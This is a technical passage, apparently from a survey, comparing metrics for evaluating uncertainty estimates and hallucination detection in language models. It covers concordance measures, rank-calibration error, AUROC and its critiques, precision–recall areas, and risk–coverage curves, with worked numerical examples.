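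For X, the two ranks differ by 2 for a, by 1 for b and c, and by 0 for d. The usual formula gives ρ = 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1 + 0)/(4 × 15) = 0.4, and (0.4 + 1)/2 is 0.7, as before.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation as a rank correlation between uncertainty and some indicator of risk, with AUROC as the most common choice. Reporting Spearman's ρ is reasonable when few answers share a grade, but with many shared grades it has the same defect as Kendall's tau. If half the answers are right and half wrong, a perfect ranking without ties gets a ρ of only about 0.87 when tied labels share their average rank, while its CPA is 1.

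CPA has a different problem with shared grades, because its weights depend on which grades occur. Suppose a judge gives 10 answers a 0, 10 answers a 1 and 80 answers a 2. Each pair of answers graded 1 and 2 has weight 1. If one more answer then gets a 1.5, the weight of all those pairs rises to 2, because two cut-offs now separate them.

Walz and colleagues therefore propose a successor, the coefficient of monotone association (CMA), which weights each pair by the difference between the average ranks of its two grades. In this example, the extra answer changes the weight of those pairs only from 45 to 46. CMA equals CPA when the labels are binary or when all the qualities differ, so the link to Spearman's correlation holds for both measures. CMA is the safer choice when judges use only a few round numbers and use some of them much more often than others.

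### Reading and comparing the numbers

All these measures give 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, but values in between can't be compared across measures. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* gives an example where the score and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. With the outcome cut at its median, the AUROC is 0.883. With the full range of outcomes, CPA is 0.893 but the C-index is 0.795. A researcher who replaced binary labels with fine grades and switched from AUROC to the C-index could therefore see a fall of almost 0.09 even though the uncertainty estimate had not changed. When Walz and colleagues re-scored the language-model data of Huang and colleagues, they concentrated on CMA because it depends less on how finely the grader divides the scale.

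They also provide confidence intervals and a test of whether two methods have the same C-index or the same CMA on the same answers. The test accounts for how often two methods make similar mistakes, which matters because most papers compare methods on one shared set of questions. In simulations with continuous data, the CMA version of the test gave valid results with as few as 50 observations.

Their formulas can also be used to calculate how many extra answers a cut-off requires. If the score and the quality are normally distributed and only weakly related, AUROC with a cut-off at the median needs about 1.5 times as many answers as the C-index or CMA to tell the score from a random one. When experts have to grade the answers, avoiding the cut-off saves them a lot of work, assuming the fine grades are accurate.

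A single average cannot show that two methods suit different purposes. X and Y, for example, tie on both the C-index and CPA. CPA also gives the most weight to cut-offs near the middle of the ranking. With many answers of different quality, a cut-off that 1% of answers fail has about 4% of the weight of one that half fail. Someone who needs to catch a few dangerous answers would therefore learn little from CPA and more from a plot of AUROC against the cut-off, which uses numbers already computed for CPA.

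### When the order of the grades is doubtful

CPA depends only on the order of the qualities, not the gaps between them. Suppose the four answers had qualities of 1.0, 0.99, 0.98 and 0. X's mistakes would then be trivial, because it would have misordered only the three nearly perfect answers. Y would have given the worthless answer more confidence than two nearly perfect ones. Both would still have a CPA of 0.7 and a C-index of 0.667, because the order is unchanged. If the gaps are meaningful, a measure that uses the grades themselves, such as a rejection curve based on average quality, can distinguish the two methods.

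Neither measure can detect when the quality scores put answers in the wrong order. By word overlap, the incomplete answer "Tommy" from the previous section scores 0.5 and the correct "The shark was called Bruce" only 0.33. A method that assigned higher confidence to the correct answer would be penalized for that pair. A cut-off of 0.3 would at least have put both answers in the same class. More generally, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that common correctness functions disagree substantially, and that the ranking of uncertainty methods changes with the function used.

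Random noise in the grades also lowers the C-index. If half of the pairs with unequal grades differ only because of noise in the judge's scores, a method that ranks true quality perfectly will have a C-index of 0.75 on average. CPA usually falls less, because noise mostly swaps answers that are close in rank, and those pairs have low weights. This weighting helps little if hundreds of answers have nearly the same quality, since a small error can then move an answer a long way in the ranking. Rounding the grades to levels that the judge can reliably tell apart removes many of the pairs that differ only because of noise.

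### Rank-calibration error

Huang and colleagues took another route with the rank-calibration error (RCE), which looks at average quality instead of pairs. They start from the idea that answers with higher uncertainty should be worse on average. Let the expected quality of an answer be the average quality of all answers with the same uncertainty. An uncertainty estimate is rank-calibrated if expected quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises. An answer among the 10% with the lowest uncertainty is then also among the 10% with the highest expected quality. RCE is the average, over all answers, of the absolute difference between two shares:

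- the share of answers whose expected quality is at least as high as this one's
- the share of answers whose uncertainty is at most as high as this one's

A rank-calibrated estimate has an RCE of 0. If the scores are continuous, a completely reversed ranking and a score unrelated to quality both have an RCE of 0.5. RCE therefore cannot distinguish a useless score from one that would be excellent with its sign changed, whereas AUROC can.

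In practice, few answers have exactly the same uncertainty. Huang and colleagues therefore sort the answers by uncertainty, divide them into bins of equal size, and compute the average quality in each bin. Suppose five bins, from the lowest uncertainty to the highest, have average qualities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. For the second bin, one of the four other bins has lower uncertainty and two have higher quality, so its two shares are 1/4 and 2/4. For the third bin, the shares are 2/4 and 1/4. For each of the remaining bins, the two shares are equal. The estimated RCE is the average difference between the shares across the five bins, which is (1/4 + 1/4)/5, or 0.1.

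The indication diagram plots these positions with one bar per bin, ordered by uncertainty. The height of each bar is the bin's percentile for average quality. For a rank-calibrated estimate, the bars follow a diagonal from top left to bottom right. The answers in a bin are worse than their uncertainty suggests if the bar stops short of the diagonal, and better if it crosses it. With GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, the diagram for eccentricity, a measure of how widely a model's sampled answers spread, showed that some of the highest uncertainties belonged to good answers, which a single overall number would not have shown.

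These are some of the reported values on TriviaQA, with ROUGE-L as the measure of quality. Lower is better, and "disagreement" is one minus the average similarity between sampled answers:

| Model | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Disagreement | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.141 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.305 |

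On the GPT-3.5-turbo answers, likelihood went from the lowest AUROC to the highest as the cut-off rose. RCE needs no cut-off, and likelihood has the best RCE on these answers. But the result still depends on how the answers are graded. With METEOR, another score based on matching words, likelihood's RCE rises from 0.038 to 0.146, slightly worse than the 0.131 for disagreement. That difference is smaller than the variation between resampled datasets, so there is no clear winner with METEOR.

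### What a low RCE means

Huang and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong labels, exactly one strictly decreasing transformation turns an uncertainty estimate with an RCE of zero into a calibrated confidence. The transformation replaces each uncertainty with the share of answers at that level that are right, so if 70% are right, the new confidence is 70%. It is strictly decreasing because the estimate is rank-calibrated. Conversely, any strictly decreasing transformation of a calibrated confidence gives an uncertainty estimate with an RCE of zero, since it only reverses the order.

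The theorem applies only to perfect scores. Huang and colleagues also show that a confidence score's RCE and its expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, can take any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5. A low value of one therefore doesn't imply a low value of the other.

More seriously, RCE measures the direction of the relationship but not its strength. Suppose a score has only two values and splits the answers into equal groups, one 51% right and the other 49% right. If the 51% group has the lower uncertainty, the RCE is zero, although the AUROC is 0.51, barely above chance. If the groups were 99% and 1% right, the RCE would still be zero but the AUROC would be 0.99. Similarly, in the example with five bins, the estimate would stay at 0.1 if the two misplaced averages were 0.41 and 0.89 instead of 0.6 and 0.7.

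The estimate can also be unstable when the relationship is weak. With 1,000 answers in each of the two groups, chance would reverse their observed order nearly one time in five, making the estimated RCE 1 instead of 0. More bins make such jumps smaller but bias the estimate. If a continuous score is unrelated to quality, the averages of 20 bins come out in random order, and the expected estimate is 0.35, although the true RCE is 0.5. With coarse scores, all the bins can have the same average confidence, in which case the estimate is always 0.5. If GPT-3.5-turbo gave nearly the same figure every time, this may be why its stated confidence had an RCE of 0.487 on Natural Questions, a set of queries to Google's search engine.

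Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of RCE lacks a thorough statistical analysis. They report its variation over 20 resampled datasets, which helps detect instability but would not reveal a bias. RCE and its diagram are most useful for finding ranges of uncertainty where higher uncertainty does not go with lower average quality. To learn how well a score separates good answers from bad ones, a researcher also needs a measure such as the C-index or CMA.

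## What does an AUROC of 0.8 tell you in practice?

An AUROC of 0.8 means that if you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one has the higher uncertainty 80% of the time. To work out how many errors the uncertainty estimate would catch, you also need the base error rate, a threshold and the shape of the ROC curve.

### From pairs to flagged answers

Suppose the uncertainties of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width, with the mean for wrong answers d standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to d = 1.19. A threshold that flags 10% of the right answers is 1.28 standard deviations above their mean, which is 0.09 above the mean for wrong answers. It therefore flags Φ(−0.09), or 46%, of the wrong answers.

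For 1,000 answers, the results depend heavily on how many are wrong to begin with:

| Base error rate | Wrong answers | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 9 | 98 | 9% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 400 | 185 | 60 | 76% | 28% |

In the first case a reviewer reads 107 answers to find 9 errors, and in the second, 245 answers to find 185 errors. The first review might still be worth doing for drug doses, but hardly for quiz answers.

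Being flagged multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by the share of wrong answers flagged divided by the share of right answers flagged. Here the multiplier is 46/10, or 4.6, so odds of 1 to 49 become roughly 1 to 11, and odds of 2 to 3 become roughly 3 to 1.

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives a way to convert AUROC into an average share of errors caught, without choosing a threshold or assuming a shape for the distributions. Suppose a reviewer flags the most uncertain answers, and the share flagged is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The average share of errors caught is then the AUROC times the share of correct answers, plus half the base error rate. With an AUROC of 0.8, that is 79% at a base error rate of 2% and 68% at a base error rate of 40%. A random ranking would catch 50% in both cases, and a perfect one would catch 99% and 80%.

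### How precise is the number?

The two cases also differ in how accurately 1,000 answers can pin down the AUROC. Hanley and McNeil published the usual formula for its standard error in 1982. With w wrong answers, r right answers and an AUROC of A,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (w × r).

Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty than one random right answer. Q₂ is the probability that one random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than each of two random right ones. The formula approximates them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A), which are 0.667 and 0.711 when A is 0.8.

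With 20 wrong and 980 right answers, the standard error is 0.06, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. With 400 wrong and 600 right answers, the standard error is 0.015 and the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.83. The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ make these standard errors somewhat too large. The exact values for the normal distributions in this example are 0.049 and 0.014.

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. By the same formula, an evaluation with a 2% base error rate would need about 16,000 answers to match the precision of 1,000 answers at 40%, so accurate models need much larger test sets. A difference of 0.03 between two methods is weak evidence that one is better if the test set contained only 20 errors. However, methods scored on the same answers share some of the sampling error, so their difference is usually more precise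 than their separate intervals suggest.

### Equal areas under different curves

The 46% in the example depends on both distributions having the same width. If the scores of the wrong answers are more or less spread out than those of the right answers, the curve is different even at the same AUROC. The next table gives the share of errors caught by three methods, all with an AUROC of 0.8. The scores of the right answers have a standard deviation of 1 in all three.

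| Right answers flagged | Wrong answers have SD 0.5 | Wrong answers have SD 1 | Wrong answers have SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 13% | 41% |
| 10% | 25% | 46% | 62% |
| 30% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 97% | 88% | 83% |

In the last column, many errors have very high uncertainty, so a strict threshold catches them with few false alarms. Other errors have such low uncertainty that even a threshold that flags half the right answers misses 17% of the errors. In the first column, the errors cluster at an uncertainty slightly above that of the typical right answer, so a strict threshold catches almost none of them and a lenient one catches nearly all. The last method therefore suits a team that can tolerate few false alarms, while the first suits one that must miss as few errors as possible.

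ROC curves often cross. Hand points out that researchers mostly compare methods of similar quality, and that curves lying close together are unlikely to keep the same order along their whole length. He cites a 1998 comparison of classifiers in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on models that answer questions about medical images. For Lingshu-32B, the average entropy over an answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.746 and the maximum entropy had 0.747. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on the answers with the highest uncertainty, was 0.748 for the average and 0.620 for the maximum. Two methods with such similar AUROCs can only differ that much if their ROC curves cross, and here the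 average was much better at putting errors at the very top of the list of answers ranked by uncertainty.

### Comparing different models

Everything so far concerns methods tested on the same answers. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues that AUROCs for error detection cannot be compared directly between models. Each model gets different questions wrong, so each AUROC is calculated using a different set of "correct" and "incorrect" labels.

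Comparing two models by AUROC can be misleading. For example, Model A answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of its 40 errors, 30 are obvious, with higher uncertainty than every right answer. The other 10 are subtle, and their uncertainties are distributed like those of the right answers, so a subtle error has higher uncertainty than a right answer only half the time. The AUROC is (30 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/40, or 0.875. Model B makes the same 10 subtle errors but correctly answers the 30 questions where Model A made obvious errors, with uncertainties distributed like those of its other right answers. Its AUROC is only 0.5, although it gets 90 questions right.

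Model B is nevertheless better. It gets 90 answers right and 10 wrong without rejecting any, while model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong after rejecting its 30 most uncertain answers. B's AUROC is lower because B no longer makes the errors that were easy to detect.

Ashukha and colleagues studied image classifiers, but their argument applies equally to language models. It does not apply when the labels are the same for every model. Their example is detecting inputs from outside the training domain, where an input's origin doesn't depend on the model. It is also safe to compare several methods on one model if they all score the same answers. Lawal and colleagues used one set of labels per model for all nine methods, so their comparisons within a model are sound. Their best method, a classifier trained on the models' internal states, had an AUROC of 0.93 on MedGemma-4B and 0.80 on LLaVA-v1.6-7B,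 but this difference doesn't show that it extracted better information from MedGemma-4B.

Huang and colleagues make a similar but looser claim, that AUROC and several other measures depend strongly on how well the model performs and can therefore mislead. Their example uses the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. If every answer has a quality between 0.9 and 1, that area will be high for any uncertainty estimate, even a random one. This doesn't happen with AUROC, because a random estimate has an expected AUROC of 0.5 however accurate the model is.

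AUROC does not depend on the base error rate itself. If you duplicated every right answer in a test set, together with its uncertainty, the base error rate would fall but the AUROC would stay the same, because the number of correctly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs would both double. In practice, though, a better model's errors are rarely a random sample of the weaker model's errors. It makes different ones, as model B did, and this changes the distribution of uncertainty among the wrong answers.

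*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses AUROC in a study of six datasets because it is unaffected by differences in the balance of right and wrong answers. But a method's AUROC may still be lower on one dataset because the errors there are harder to spot, not because the method works less well.

### Pooled answers and the length of the answer

A test set often mixes several kinds of question, some much harder than others. A score can then achieve a high AUROC by separating the easy kinds from the hard ones, even if it doesn't separate right from wrong answers to questions of the same kind.

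Agnimo and colleagues found something close to this on RAGTruth, where people had marked unsupported passages in answers from 2023 models. For Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in the answer had an AUROC of 0.75. The best uncertainty estimate, a method based on the model's attention weights, reached 0.69. The researchers sorted the answers by length into five groups of about equal size. The error rate rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest, but within the groups the mean AUROC of length was only 0.54 to 0.57.

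A rough calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose the error rates of the three middle groups were evenly spaced between 27% and 85%. In about 83% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the two answers would then come from different groups. Scoring each answer by its group's error rate alone would give an AUROC of about 0.74.

The labels contribute to this because an answer counted as wrong here if it had even one marked passage, and a longer answer has more places for one. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing an unsupported statement, independently of the others, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would count as wrong. Automatic grading can add a separate length bias. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, so length may partly indicate the task.

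Some uncertainty estimates depend on length by construction. Sequence likelihood is a product of token probabilities, so it tends to fall as an answer gets longer. On the same Llama 2 13B answers, its AUROC was 0.63. Perplexity, which averages over the tokens and so removes most of the effect of length, had an AUROC of 0.35, well below chance. Within the length groups, the AUROC of sequence likelihood was near or below chance for both Llama models. But for Mistral 7B it was between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups, so length does not explain its performance there.

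Agnimo and colleagues caution that length still varies somewhat within each group, and that the comparison does not isolate the causal effect of length. They could not repeat the comparison on their long Wikipedia answers because nearly all of them stopped at the 256-token limit, including more than 99% of those from Llama 2 13B.

Pooling can also give a good method a low score. Suppose a test set has two tasks of equal size, and half the answers in each are right. In the first, every right answer has an uncertainty of 1 and every wrong answer 2. In the second, the values are 3 and 4. The method separates right from wrong perfectly in each task, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the right answers in the second task have higher uncertainty than the wrong answers in the first. Length had the same AUROC on RAGTruth, where it could barely rank answers of similar length.

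The pooled AUROC is relevant if a single threshold will apply to the whole mixture and the mixture in use will resemble the test set. On RAGTruth, for example, flagging long answers would have caught many errors. If each task can have its own threshold, or the mixture may change, the AUROC within each group is more informative.

It also helps to include a trivial score in the comparison, as Agnimo and colleagues did with length. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the similarity between the wording of the correct and the hallucinated answer, computed without access to the model. This score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of four datasets in their study whose prompts contained the answers. It performed at chance on the two datasets where models wrote their own answers freely. An AUROC of 0.95 on HaluEval therefore does not show that a method measures uncertainty.

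### Hand's objection: different costs for different methods

Hand argues that AUROC is an incoherent summary of a method's average usefulness across the possible harms of its mistakes, because it weights those harms differently for different methods. People often treat it as such a summary because it covers every threshold.

His argument starts from the two ways in which a threshold can go wrong. It can miss a wrong answer or flag a right one. Let c be the cost of a missed error divided by the sum of the two costs, so that c is 0.5 if they are equally bad and 0.9 if a missed error is nine times as bad. In units of that sum, the loss per answer is

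c × (missed errors as a share of all answers) + (1 − c) × (false alarms as a share of all answers).

Each value of c has a best threshold. If the probability of error rises with the uncertainty, the best threshold flags every answer whose probability of being wrong is above 1 − c. When a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.9, so the best threshold flags every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

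Since the costs are often unknown, one might average the minimum loss over many values of c. Hand shows that AUROC corresponds to one such average, which uses each answer's uncertainty as the threshold in turn and treats each threshold as the best choice for some value of c. The average loss is then 2 × (share wrong) × (share right) × (1 − AUROC). The values of c come from the method's own scores, so different methods are generally scored under different costs.

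AUROC can weight the relative severity of missed errors and false alarms very differently for different methods. With a base error rate of 40% and normal distributions of equal width, a method with an AUROC of 0.6 has more than 99% of the weight on cases where a missed error is between half and four times as bad as a false alarm. For a method with an AUROC of 0.9, the figure is only about 30%, because most of its answers are either very likely or very unlikely to be wrong. How bad a missed error is relative to a false alarm depends on the application, so it should be the same for both methods. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers to decide who is taller.

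His alternative, the H-measure, fixes the weights in advance. By default they follow the Beta(2,2) distribution, whose density is 6c(1 − c). It is highest when the two costs are equal and falls to zero at the extremes. The average minimum loss is then compared with that of a useless score:

H = 1 − (average minimum loss) ÷ (average minimum loss of a useless score).

H is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Someone who considers missed errors worse can use Beta(4,2) instead, though Hand recommends reporting the default as well so that results remain comparable.

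Unlike AUROC, H depends on the base error rate. In the two cases at the start of this section, both with an AUROC of 0.8, H is about 0.29 when the base error rate is 40% and about 0.02 when it is 2%. The second value is low because the default weights favour roughly equal costs for a missed error and a false alarm. If errors are rare and missing one is no worse than a false alarm, the best policy is to flag almost nothing, so the uncertainty estimate hardly matters. The R package that Anagnostopoulos and Hand maintain for the H-measure now has a different default, intended to keep the treatment of costs balanced when one class is much larger than the other.

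Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They instead draw the threshold and the costs independently: the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen answer, and every value of c is equally likely. If right and wrong answers also count equally overall, the expected loss is

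(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

The same distribution of costs now applies to every method, and a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. AUROC can therefore also be interpreted through balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers left unflagged. With an AUROC of 0.8, a threshold set at the score of a randomly chosen answer has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.65. Even a perfect ranking reaches only 0.75, because most random thresholds are poor.

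Flach and colleagues also show that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve. Unlike the older measure, H depends on the base error rate and uses Beta(2,2) weights instead of equal ones. Hand himself calls the choice of Beta(2,2) arbitrary.

The reply removes the contradiction, but it assumes a user who sets thresholds without regard to misclassification costs. A developer who tunes a threshold on validation data is closer to the user Hand assumes, even if the threshold is never quite optimal. Neither side disputes that AUROC is coherent as the probability of ranking a random pair correctly. However, a higher AUROC does not necessarily mean a lower loss in a particular application. Someone who knows the misclassification costs and the base error rate can calculate the loss at a chosen threshold directly.

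### Precision–recall curves

In error detection, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The precision–recall curve plots one against the other as the threshold falls. Many researchers report the area under this curve (AUPRC) when errors are rare, because precision depends on the base error rate. In the first table of this section, the same point on the ROC curve gives a precision of 9% at a base error rate of 2% and 76% at 40%. The ROC curve is identical in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference, but the precision–recall curve does.

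The drawback of AUPRC is that its value for a useless score equals the base error rate. Lawal and colleagues tested RadFlag, a method based on agreement between samples, on answers from MedGemma-4B, 76.5% of which were wrong. RadFlag's AUPRC was 73.1%, slightly below that base rate, and its AUROC was 37.0%, far below chance. Another method, SelfCheckGPT, had a higher AUPRC on LLaVA-v1.6-7B than on LLaVA-Med-7B (80.6% against 76.3%), although its AUROC was much lower (55.5% against 76.3%). The base error rate was 74.0% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B and 57.3% for LLaVA-Med-7B.

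Agnimo and colleagues measure the area under the precision-recall curve with average precision, which averages the precision at each wrong answer in the ranking. They warn that joining the curve's points with straight lines can overstate the area. If a score is the same for every answer, the straight-line method gives (1 + error rate) / 2. With 2% errors, this useless score would get 0.51, while average precision would give it 0.02.

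McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC whenever one class is rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of those, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Their main theorem expresses both measures in terms of false alarms, the right answers that are flagged when the threshold is set at each wrong answer's uncertainty in turn. AUROC is one minus the average share of right answers that are false alarms, and AUPRC is one minus the average share of flagged answers that are false alarms. Few answers are flagged at a high threshold, so a false alarm there affects AUPRC more than one at a low threshold. The choice between the measures therefore depends on which part of the ranking matters,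 and the rarity of wrong answers does not determine that.

Methods P and Q from the first section show the effect. From most to least uncertain, they rank the ten answers as follows:

- Method P: W W W R R R R R R W
- Method Q: W R W R R W W R R R

Method Q ranks a right answer directly above a wrong one in two places, and swapping either pair would raise its AUROC by 1/24, or 0.042. Swapping the second and third answers would raise its AUPRC by 0.083, while swapping the fifth and sixth would raise it by 0.025.

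P's AUROC is only slightly higher than Q's (0.75 against 0.71), but its AUPRC is much higher (0.85 against 0.68). This is because P's three most uncertain answers are all wrong, and the error in its most confident answer lowers AUPRC only a little. If AUPRC is calculated for finding right answers instead, starting with the most confident, the order reverses, with Q at 0.84 and P at 0.73. AUROC is the same either way. A paper that reports AUPRC should therefore state whether wrong or right answers are the positive class.

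McDermott and colleagues also prove that AUPRC can favour groups in which the positive class is more common. In one simulation, the positive class made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other, and the researchers repeatedly chose the best of several random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. The theorem assumes well-calibrated scores and a large gap between the groups in how common the positive class is, and results were mixed on real datasets with smaller gaps. For language models, the groups could be topics, and selecting a method by AUPRC might then favour the topics where the model makes most of its errors.

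They recommend AUROC for general comparisons and for applications where missing an error has serious consequences. They think it doesn't matter that AUROC can look misleadingly high when errors are rare, because a comparison depends only on which method scores higher. That is reasonable for choosing between methods, but a reader who wants to know how much work a method would save still needs the precision. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list will be used, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. A team that can check only the 50 most uncertain answers out of 10,000 is in a similar position.

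## How do rejection curves score an uncertainty estimate?

A rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a program rejects more and more of the uncertain ones. Researchers usually want to reduce each method's curve to one number, but which of two methods scores better can depend on how they do it.

### From a ranking to a curve

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, studied classifiers for microarray data, which record the activity of many genes at once. Earlier comparisons had made each classifier label every sample, however unsure it was. To draw an accuracy–rejection curve, one sorts the answers by uncertainty, rejects the most uncertain, computes the accuracy of the rest, and repeats until one answer is left. The curve plots this accuracy on the vertical axis against the share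 of answers rejected on the horizontal axis.

The risk–coverage curve shows the same information the other way round. Its horizontal axis is coverage, the share of answers kept, and its vertical axis is selective risk, the error rate among them. Here are the values for methods P and Q, the two rankings of ten answers from the first section, and for a perfect ranking:

| Answers kept | Errors kept, P | Selective risk, P | Errors kept, Q | Selective risk, Q | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
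|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 3 | 38% | 25% |
| 9 | 3 | 33% | 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 4 | 40% | 40% |

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all coverages. Geifman and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Lower is better, and AURC is 0.358 for P and 0.238 for Q. AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, is the average accuracy of the answers kept. With right-or-wrong labels the two areas add up to 1, so AUARC is 0.642 for P and 0.762 for Q. Q is clearly better on both measures, although P has the higher AUROC (0.75 against 0.708).

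To see why, consider how much each error adds. An error in position t, counting from the most confident answer, is among the answers kept in every row from t onwards, and in row k it adds 1/k to the selective risk. Its contribution to AURC is therefore

(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n.

P's most confident answer is wrong, and that error alone contributes 0.293 of P's total of 0.358. Q's four errors contribute 0.110, 0.085, 0.034 and 0.010.

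The same formula helps explain a result on medical images. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a neural network, Swin-Tiny, with an ensemble that averaged its probabilities with those of a second network. On 917 images of cervical cells, Swin-Tiny was 96.6% accurate and the ensemble was 97.3% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the ensemble had a lower AURC in each of the five test folds, averaging 0.0022 against Swin-Tiny's 0.0045. With the folds pooled, the ensemble made no errors among its most confident 72.8% of predictions, while Swin-Tiny's first error came after 18.3%. By the formula, that one error contributes about 0.0019 to Swin-Tiny's pooled AURC of 0.0072, nearly as much as the 0.0020 contributed by all 25 of the ensemble's errors together.

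Swin-Tiny's pooled AURC is much higher than its average over the folds. Albzour and Lam rescaled the confidences separately in each fold, so the pooled ranking mixes scores on slightly different scales. They therefore used the values for each fold to test for significance.

Small differences in the calculation also matter when there are few answers. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, averages the selective risk over every number of answers from 1 to n, as in the example above. Albzour and Lam join the points with straight lines and divide the area underneath by the width from 1/n to 1, which would give P 0.320 and Q 0.242. With hundreds of answers, the two calculations nearly agree. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting which questions a language model will get right, describes accuracy–rejection curves as always ending at 100% accuracy, when no answers are left.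 That endpoint is a convention, because there is nothing to grade there, and P's accuracy is 0% just before it.

### Partly right answers and tied scores

Rejection curves need no cut-off for graded quality, because one can average the grades of the answers kept. The four answers a, b, c and d have quality 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. From most to least confident, method X ranks them b, c, a, d and method Y ranks them a, d, b, c. The average quality of the top one, two, three and four answers is 0.70, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.525 for X, and 1.00, 0.50, 0.57 and 0.525 for Y. The AUARC is 0.619 for X and 0.648 for Y. The methods tied on the C-index and CPA, but Y scores higher here because it is most confident about the perfect answer.

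If the qualities were 1.0, 0.99, 0.98 and 0, X would have an AUARC of 0.927 and Y would have 0.726, which is below the 0.743 average for a random ranking. Unlike the C-index and CPA, AUARC depends on the spacing of the grades, so it is a poor choice when a grade of 2 means only "better than 1".

The curve can also weight each error by how harmful it is. Albzour and Lam suggest this because their ensemble had a better AURC than Swin-Tiny but missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with Swin-Tiny's 10. In screening, missing an abnormality is more harmful than raising a false alarm, but AURC counts them the same. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves more generally that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and therefore the same AURC, even when one makes more harmful errors.

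Tied scores need more care with AURC than with AUROC. Suppose again that Q gives its first five answers one confidence and the rest another, with three right and two wrong answers in each group. A program that sorts these scores has to put the tied answers in some order. If the right answers in each group come first, the AURC is 0.225, slightly better than with Q's full ranking. If the wrong answers come first, it is 0.598.

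*ShiftGuard* avoids this by using the expected selective risk when each tied group is ordered randomly. In the example, this risk is 40% at every coverage, so the AURC is 0.4, the same as for a random ranking. Agnimo and colleagues instead keep tied answers in the order they appear in the data. That adds only noise if the order is unrelated to correctness, but it could bias the result if, for example, the file lists the easy questions first.

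### Why the areas need baselines

A random ranking leaves the expected error rate unchanged at every coverage, so its expected AURC is the base error rate and its expected AUARC is the model's accuracy. Even a perfect ranking includes wrong answers once coverage exceeds the model's accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies identifying molecules from mass spectra, notes that a model with many errors will have a high AURC even if its scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

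The best possible value is easy to calculate for right-or-wrong labels. Call the accuracy a. Up to a coverage of a, a perfect ranking keeps only right answers. At a higher coverage c, it has kept all the right answers, so the accuracy is a/c. For a large set of answers, the area is therefore

perfect AUARC = a + ∫ (a/c) dc from a to 1 = a × (1 − ln a).

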